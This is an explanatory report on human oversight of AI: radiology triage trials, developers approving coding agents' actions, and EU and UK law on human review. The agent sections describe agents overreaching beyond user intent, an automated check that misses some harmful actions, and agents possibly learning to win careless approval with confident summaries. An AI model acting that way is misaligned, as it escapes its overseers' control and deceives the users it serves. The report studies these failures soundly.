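With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant rise in recalls. Interval cancers are the most important test of safety, because a method that saved work by missing tumours would produce more of them. The trial aimed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 per cent, and it did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

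Removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more tumours by itself, so the extra ones were probably found because of the marks and the visible scores. The trial introduced these together with the sorting, so it cannot separate their effects. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not show what the remaining radiologist contributed. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's reports measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis is a real possibility, because the AI group had 68 cancers at the earliest stage, before they invade surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group.

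### Newer screening trials

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every woman's images. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a method in which the AI cleared low-risk examinations on its own and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers applied both this method and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women.

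The AI method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8 per cent, and the trial could not show that this increase stayed within the limit set in advance. The increases in detection and recalls came from standard digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, detection and recalls stayed about the same, while the workload fell just as much.

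Other programmes use the AI to send cases back to people. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two radiologists first read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recalling a woman but the AI flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the suspicious areas marked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar design in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where a high AI score sent an examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. These methods do not reduce the number of first readings, but the AI can draw attention to a tumour that the radiologists missed, and it cannot stop them from seeing any mammogram.

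None of these rules follows directly from the deferral formula. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists how studies chose their cut-off scores. In one simulation, the AI alone cleared women who scored below a threshold, which the researchers chose to remove about half of the examinations. A threshold chosen this way meets a workload target, but someone still has to check whether the errors it permits are acceptable.

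### Errors that never reach a person

Deferral has a weakness because it relies on the AI's own confidence to determine which cases anyone checks. In the worked example, 36 errors remain with the better professional. She made 20 of them. The AI made the other 16 in easy cases that she never saw, so a more careful professional would not have caught them.

Confidence scores can also mislead even when they are correct on average. Suppose an AI reports 90 per cent confidence in each of 100 cases and gets 90 right. Eighty of the cases concern common patients, and it gets 76 of those right (95 per cent). The other 20 concern patients with a rare condition, and it gets only 14 right (70 per cent). A professional who is right 88 per cent of the time in both groups should review the rare cases and leave the common ones to the AI. But all the cases have the same score, so a rule that sends her those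 scored below 88 per cent would send her none. New equipment or a different mix of patients can make the scores even less reliable. If the AI starts making more errors but remains confident, it will send people a smaller share of its errors when more of them need review.

In the earlier studies of the MASAI breast-screening software, only 45 per cent of interval cancers had been in the top tenth, so under the Swedish rule more than half would have had only one reader. A second reader would not have found all of these. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31 per cent) and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

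The Spanish researchers could look for cancers the AI had missed, because radiologists had read all the images as usual. A hospital that adopted the method to save work would no longer have those readings. It would learn of a missed cancer only when a later screening found it or the woman became ill.

### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Sorting also changes how often reviewers see a cancer. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, screening found cancer in about one woman in 157. If 88 per cent of those cancers were in the top tenth by risk, as the earlier studies suggest, a radiologist would see a cancer about once in 18 examinations on the high-risk list and about once in 1,200 on the other. A radiologist who reads only high-risk images might begin to see cancer in harmless shadows, while one who reads only the others might stop expecting to find any, like Bainbridge's operators watching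 an uneventful display.

This concern is plausible, but the Swedish trial did not test it. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read examinations from the AI group or the comparison group. They therefore read unsorted images in about half of their sessions, which would have kept the ordinary range of cases familiar. They would lose that exposure if a hospital sorted every examination. The extra recalls in the Spanish trial might reflect a changed sense of what is normal, but the AI's marks could also explain them, and recalls did not rise with tomosynthesis, which counts against a general effect.

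Reviewers' accuracy can change for other reasons as well. A professional who gets 90 per cent of hard cases right when they are scattered through her day may do worse with 200 in a row, so a deferral rule based on her earlier accuracy can be wrong from the first week. Trainees who never see easy cases may also struggle to learn the hard ones.

### Random samples of easy cases

An organisation can address several of these objections by sending professionals a random sample of the cases the AI would have decided alone. In the worked example, a 5 per cent sample adds 40 easy cases to the 200 hard ones. Mixing them in without a label keeps reviewers in touch with ordinary cases and prevents them from identifying the cases where the AI was confident and skimming those. If reviewers answer before they see the AI's output, the sample also measures their accuracy on easy cases, which learning to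 defer requires.

The sample's main use is to show when the AI's confidence is no longer reliable. It will catch few errors itself, because at 98 per cent accuracy, 40 easy cases contain less than one error on average. An organisation could investigate whenever it finds three or more errors among the 40. If the AI is still 98 per cent accurate, this will happen by chance in about 5 per cent of samples. If its accuracy on easy cases has dropped to 90 per cent, it will happen in about 78 per cent.

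A smaller decline is much harder to detect. If accuracy falls to 96 per cent, the AI makes twice as many errors as before, but a single sample will trigger the alarm only about one time in five. The organisation would have to combine several samples or draw larger ones. It could also take more cases from groups on which the AI has had little testing, such as the patients with the rare condition, since a random sample of 40 may contain hardly any of them.

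These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error in the sample, which the experiments on missed errors give little reason to expect. Planting known mistakes among the cases would show how many reviewers catch. Where the truth emerges later, as with many cancers, the organisation can also compare the AI's confident decisions with patients' outcomes. There may be no later evidence of whether refusing a benefit claim was right, so the only check may be a second caseworker who judges the sampled claims afresh.

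## Approving the actions of AI agents

Screening software gives a radiologist one result for each woman, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and its user sees a stream of requests to run commands, edit files or send messages. Any of these steps can do harm before there is a finished result to check. Most of the research concerns software developers, many of whom already work this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, in which the share of respondents using agents rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 59 per cent in a smaller survey in April 2026.

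### When a person can step in

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database. She can control its work in four ways:

| Arrangement | What she decides | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | Whether the agent may run each command | What the steps add up to |
| Approve a plan | Whether the agent should copy the records, test the copy and delete the originals | A mistake in carrying out the plan |
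| Set limits in advance | What the agent may do freely, must ask about or may never do | Situations her rules did not anticipate |
| Review the finished work | Whether to accept the new database | Harm that she can no longer undo |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. Many products therefore combine these arrangements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

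Requiring the engineer to approve each step appears to give her the most control, because nothing happens until she agrees, but it also produces the most requests. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar requests.

### Anthropic's data on approving each step

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides the most data on how people approve the actions of AI agents. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of its permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them.

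The 97 per cent approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully users read the requests. If five of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5 per cent, only slightly fewer than someone who approves every request without reading it. The figure for plans is hard to compare with this rate, because a user may reject a safe plan when she would rather do the job another way.

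An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check, an AI model that reviews actions before they run and blocks those that seem harmful or go beyond what the user wanted. The totals Anthropic published are enough to fill in this table:

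| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the 1,053 commands, and the check stopped 89.0 per cent. Adding human review to the check would have stopped six more, raising the total to 89.6 per cent. If the testers had been as good at spotting the 116 commands that the check missed as they were at spotting the rest, they would have caught about 16 or 17 of them. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

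Testers stopped dangerous commands about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more requests. This drop fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, since testers approved dangerous commands about 83 per cent of the time even early on.

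### How much the experiment shows

Anthropic had built the check and was justifying a product change that would soon make it the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. An engineer responsible for real customer records might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Both should have made the task easier than it is at work.

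The check's false alarms also matter, because a check that blocked every action would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic does not report how often they occurred in this experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The sample of 52 is small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but the missed cases are a reason not to assume that the 89 per cent rate would hold in everyday use.

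Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model classified 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval, and 2.4 per cent of those with the check, as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose which method to use. If they switch to manual approval for risky jobs, as the company advises, serious harm will be more common in those sessions even if people review them well.

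The 13.6 per cent figure is still not a reliable estimate for working developers. But to match the check, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and caring about their own code seems unlikely to make that much difference.

### How developers supervise agents

Developers' own accounts suggest that they put their effort into something other than approving agents' actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, most of them highly experienced. The developers supervised agents by configuring them beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. They rarely watched, however, and most gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the outcome.

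Reviewing the agent's work afterwards was the most common topic in the interviews. The developers took several shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming summaries. They also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Others were stricter, including one who said, "I read every single line." Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and agents have since taken on longer tasks. The study is therefore better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

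For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects, then studied developers' discussions on Reddit. They found that developers concentrated their effort on planning, passed some of the supervision to other agents, and turned corrections they kept repeating into standing instructions.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers apply little of this care to individual permission requests. Of 203 developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Developers can read code when they choose, but a permission request interrupts other work, and to judge it they must predict an effect that may never appear in the code, such as the exposure of a password.

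Seventy per cent of developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Knowing about such problems probably does not make people careless. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had been using them. The answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be sensible.

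### Whether the alternatives work better

If people are bad at approving an AI agent's individual steps, an organisation could ask them to judge something else, but each alternative has had disappointing results in at least one experiment.

A plan shows what the agent intends to do, and people can be too easily satisfied by it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers found by a web-browsing agent. They recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap is only suggestive. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the process had looked reasonable. In a further study, an improved display helped people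 find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident in the agent.

Limits set in advance seem to avoid the problem of attention altogether. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such limits with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through an imaginary day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on those that an automated review passed to them, and a third wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

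The group with rules blocked 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who had to decide on each action and 54 per cent for those with the automated review. The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, though Yan did not test this. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered. A professional organisation could write such rules centrally, for example to stop any agent from deleting customer records, instead of relying on each employee to commit to them.

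Reviewing finished work gives people more time, but they may not use it. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who could program in Python used an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden mistake. The code passed the tests provided, but the researchers had warned participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5.

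Seeing the agent fail seemed to help participants only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done a correct piece of work in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others. The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they fixed the mistake. They spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and under six on those where they missed it.

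### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these are symptoms of a deeper problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do her own work and supervise the agent at the same time. She can't keep up with the agent's output, so she relies on shortcuts and approves out of habit, while her own skills fade from lack of practice.

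They add that training could make this worse. If a company trains its agents to treat users' approval as success, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired users will accept. These careless approvals would then make the agents even harder to supervise.

The evidence is uneven. The testers' decline over a session supports the claim about attention. Testing the claim about skill requires studies that follow people for months or years, and those on doctors have given mixed results. In the hidden-mistake experiment, programmers who used agents often were no worse at fixing mistakes than those who did not, though 36 participants could easily be too few to reveal a real difference. The training loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it occurs. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Samir Passi is an author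 of both papers.

They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Fewer, better decisions | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all its changes together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The organisation tracks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant |
| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI |
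| Scheduling | Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Job design | The person who approves an action does not gain from approving it |

The paper does not test these remedies, and some could conflict. Friction on every request would add to the tedium that causes approval fatigue, so it makes sense only when there are few requests. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

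One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. There are some signs of adaptation, however. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent approve more of its own actions but also interrupt it more often. These users may be moving from approving steps to watching for trouble, though the figures do not measure whether they interrupt at the right moments.

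Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but say that tired people don't read explanations carefully and that no display can fix an excessive workload. The study in which a better display made people faster and more confident, but no more accurate, supports them.

The last objection is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on users' preferences cannot produce it if users approve actions carelessly.

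Anthropic's experiment suggests a harder objection, which is that a machine could do much of the overseeing. Mitchell and colleagues propose automated checks as a supplement to human review, but in the experiment the check did nearly all the overseeing and people added very little. If that holds in real use, keeping people alert through hundreds of routine requests may not be worth the effort, and their attention would be better spent on decisions that a check cannot make.

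### What a person can usefully approve

The clearest of these is the goal, because only the user knows what she meant. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan is a good place to catch a misunderstanding, because correcting it there takes a sentence instead of a day's work. The plan should list the assumptions the agent has made and anything it will delete, send or publish. The agent may still carry out an approved plan incorrectly.

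Steps that nobody can undo deserve separate approval. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers set similar limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure, and others who do not let the agent send messages to colleagues unreviewed. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article. Nobody has tested whether people review requests to approve such steps better than the testers did.

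The information in an approval request probably affects how well people judge it. A step can look harmless but break an earlier instruction from the user. For example, an accountant might tell an agent to send the auditor only totals, and later be asked to approve sending the auditor a file called "report". She could not tell from the request that the file lists every invoice. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge requests of this general kind. They approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the next step, and 24 per cent when the screen also repeated the user's original limits and stated the combined effect of the steps. With the fuller screen, they also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests (86 per cent against 92).

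Most of the improvement came from having more information. A plain log with the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 33 per cent, and the further reduction from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the fuller screen and 16 with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, which few people would tolerate, but five would take less than three minutes.

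A lawyer could divide her work with an agent in the same way. She would approve its proposed argument, the final text of a brief and any message to the other side, but let it search databases and format footnotes without asking. Her organisation could forbid it to file anything with a court.

Automating routine approval still has drawbacks, because the check has to infer what the user has permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its earlier test, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, a mistake that an attentive user would not have made.

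She also stops following the work as it happens. An engineer who has approved nothing for three hours will, much like Bainbridge's operator, have little idea of what led up to an irreversible request. A log would let her catch up, but only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited their agents' actions. Someone who read every request would lose the most from the change, but the experiment suggests that such people are rare.

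Finally, people may give agents more to do. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how OpenAI's Codex can also pass approvals to a separate reviewing agent, so longer unattended runs are likely to become common. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers let through 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the check let through 11 per cent. An agent with the check would therefore have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions to do as much damage as one supervised by those testers. Anthropic reports that business teams using the check complete about 25 per cent more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase. But one engineer can now leave several agents running overnight, and in the morning she has to review work that she did not see them do.

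## What the law requires of human review, and whether it protects anyone

An engineer can often choose which of an agent's actions to approve. Banks, benefits offices and health insurers have less freedom, because some laws require a person to take part in decisions about other people's money, jobs or treatment. Such laws are hard to write because they must distinguish a person who makes the decision from one who only signs off on it.

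### Article 22 of the GDPR

The main European rule already in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. According to Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, this rule protects people from decisions that a system makes entirely by itself, if those decisions change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. A typical example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

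The National Law Review describes the article as a prohibition with exceptions, including automated decisions that the person consents to, that a contract makes necessary, or that national or EU law authorises. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer takes part in refusing a loan, the article may not apply, which gives lenders a reason to add nominal human approval. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, writing that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

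Courts have sometimes enforced that standard. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of driver accounts that its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff's role had been much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions and gave those drivers the protection of Article 22.

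### When a score is the decision

Sometimes the human decision-maker and the automated system belong to different organisations. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA explained in outline how it scored people but would not disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

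The court rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The most important evidence, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. The bank could not have explained the score to the applicant either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at it.

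By the same reasoning, a company that ranks job applicants for employers might be making decisions if the employers reject nearly everyone below a certain rank. The same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60, only the first clearly draws strongly on the score. The company that produces the score may not know how each customer uses it.

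Frequent agreement with a system is also an imperfect test of whether human review is genuine, as the Durham police case showed. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Many of those officers may still have considered the case properly. But if a court wrongly treats a genuine review as automated, the mistake does a loan applicant little harm, because she gains a right to contest the refusal that she would not otherwise have had.

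In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including one to Article 22 that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

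The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

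Parliament thus wrote into law what European regulators had put in guidance. It also relaxed the rule, so British organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The Act does not define "meaningful". Suppose a letting agency's software rejects a tenant and an employee confirms the rejection after looking at the score for five seconds. She had the power to change it, but she saw no payslips or references and had no time to ask for any. Under the older European guidance, which expects a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, her involvement would probably not count as meaningful. The agency would have good reason to argue that her involvement was meaningful, because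 it would then owe the tenant none of the new safeguards.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR's test is whether a person was involved. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act also specifies what that person must be able to do. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table applies the five abilities listed in Article 14 to a caseworker whose software rates benefit claims for possible fraud.

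| The overseer must be able to | For the caseworker, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Knowing that it is unreliable for self-employed people, and noticing if it suddenly flags twice as many claims |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that she may be inclined to accept a rating unchecked |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a rating of 80 ranks the claim and is not an 80 per cent chance of fraud |
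| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Paying a claim that it flagged |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting the ratings when they are plainly wrong |

Providers must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much to their judgement. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features: two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a mistaken match in those fields could lead to someone's arrest.

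The deployer must choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority mentioned earlier. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to give them the necessary support. Neither article specifies how long a review should take or how many cases one person may handle.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

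One reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards will largely determine what Article 14 means in practice. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

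The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they affect human oversight in other ways. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now organisations must only take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission may also limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

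Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office could therefore use an existing fraud tool for more than three years without meeting Article 14, although the GDPR would still apply.

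### A legal duty to be aware of bias

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), Article 14 appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (automation bias). It names no others, such as anchoring, although overseers are probably subject to several. The European Parliament had warned in an earlier opinion that a human in the loop would not always be a feasible corrective and that people could lose chances to practise their skills, but the final Act contains no such explanation.

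Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the design of the screen, but the causes of the bias also include the overseer's motivation and the way her employer organises the work, and only the deployer can change those. A clear warning may do little for a caseworker whose manager expects her to close a case every two minutes.

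The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would have to show that the overseer relied on the system more than she should have, which usually requires knowing the right answer. A later biopsy may show that a radiologist accepted a wrong result, but people may not agree on whether a job candidate deserved an interview.

Being aware of a bias may not prevent it. Physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy still reasoned worse when ChatGPT gave them flawed answers. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Most of the standards are unfinished, so such references could still be added.

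### The case against relying on human review

Ben Green made the best-known argument against such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some required that an official be free to depart from the algorithm, and others asked for involvement that was meaningful in some stronger sense. His argument has four steps:

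1. The policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes.
2. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably.
3. Human review therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
4. Meanwhile, the promise of review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to avoid responsibility for the results.

The experiments in earlier sections support the second step, but not an extreme version of it. Critical care physicians rejected or adapted much of the advice from a poor sepsis system, and even the testers who supervised a coding agent stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Human review can therefore prevent some harm but still be far too weak to justify using a system that would be unacceptable without it.

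The fourth step is the most original. It is also the hardest to prove, because it concerns what agencies would have done if they could not have pointed to a human reviewer. One suggestive case, described by the EDPS, is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsuitable cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time to challenge the system or did not understand it well enough to do so. This shows that a company counted on human review to make up for a weak product, but not that it would have kept the product off the market without that review.

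Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong, a human operator who had little control over what happened can become a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

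A death in Arizona in 2018 supports this idea but also shows its limits. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Accident investigators criticised the driver, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have braked, so blaming her was not simply unfair. But her job was to watch a system that rarely needed her, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier that people do this kind of work badly.

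A doctor who signs off on AI results could be in a weaker position than that driver. Suppose a hospital expects her to approve 200 results a day and one of them is wrong. Her name is on the report, and a patient who sues may find it easier to show that she missed a tumour than to show that the hospital gave her too much work.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues argue that some laws reward an organisation for mentioning a human without explaining what that person does. They cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. They also cite the GDPR, whose safeguards for automated decisions do not apply once a person is involved.

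The gap exists but is narrower than they suggest. People can obtain the data an organisation holds about them whether or not a human took part in the decision, and the Uber and SCHUFA rulings show that courts can treat a decision as automated even when a human nominally made it. Article 86 of the AI Act will also give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many significant decisions, even if an employee made the final choice. That right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027.

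### The case for keeping a person

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence, because reviewers can supply missing context as well as catch errors. A benefits system can process only the facts in its records, but a caseworker may learn that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. A better algorithm working from the same records would still lack that information. Such context may explain some of the approvals that clinicians in the WISeR pilot gave after the AI had withheld them.

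Review also gives people a way to contest a decision. In an appeal, unlike in routine checking, the person affected points to the alleged mistake. A caseworker might have a letter saying that two of the reports in the file concern another family, instead of having to find the one wrong rating among 100. Fatigue and lapses in attention should therefore be much smaller problems in appeals. However, appeals protect only the people who make them, and those who are ill, poor or unfamiliar with the system may be the least likely to do so.

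Finally, a named person can give reasons for a decision and answer for it. A court can question a doctor about what she considered, and her professional body can discipline her. As Elish argues, that person can be blamed unfairly, but removing them would not necessarily make the company accept the blame, and might leave nobody who had to explain the decision. The fairness of holding a reviewer responsible depends on whether they had the means to act on that responsibility.

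The EDPS tries to specify those means by listing four conditions for effective oversight, drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues. It also describes cases in which organisations failed to meet these conditions.

| Condition | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|
| The system lets the reviewer intervene and override | Nosedives by the Boeing 737 MAX, which pilots struggled to override |
| The reviewer has the information to judge the output | Polish job centres, where the display made it hard for advisers to assess the system's classification of a job seeker |
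| The reviewer has real authority to override | The same job centres, where some managers discouraged or forbade overrides |
| The reviewer intends to reduce the risks to those affected | Australia's Robodebt scheme, where staff had targets for the number of debt notices |

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment when they differed. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop them, but many processed them without proper review because their managers valued volume over accuracy. More training or a better interface would have done little to improve the reviews.

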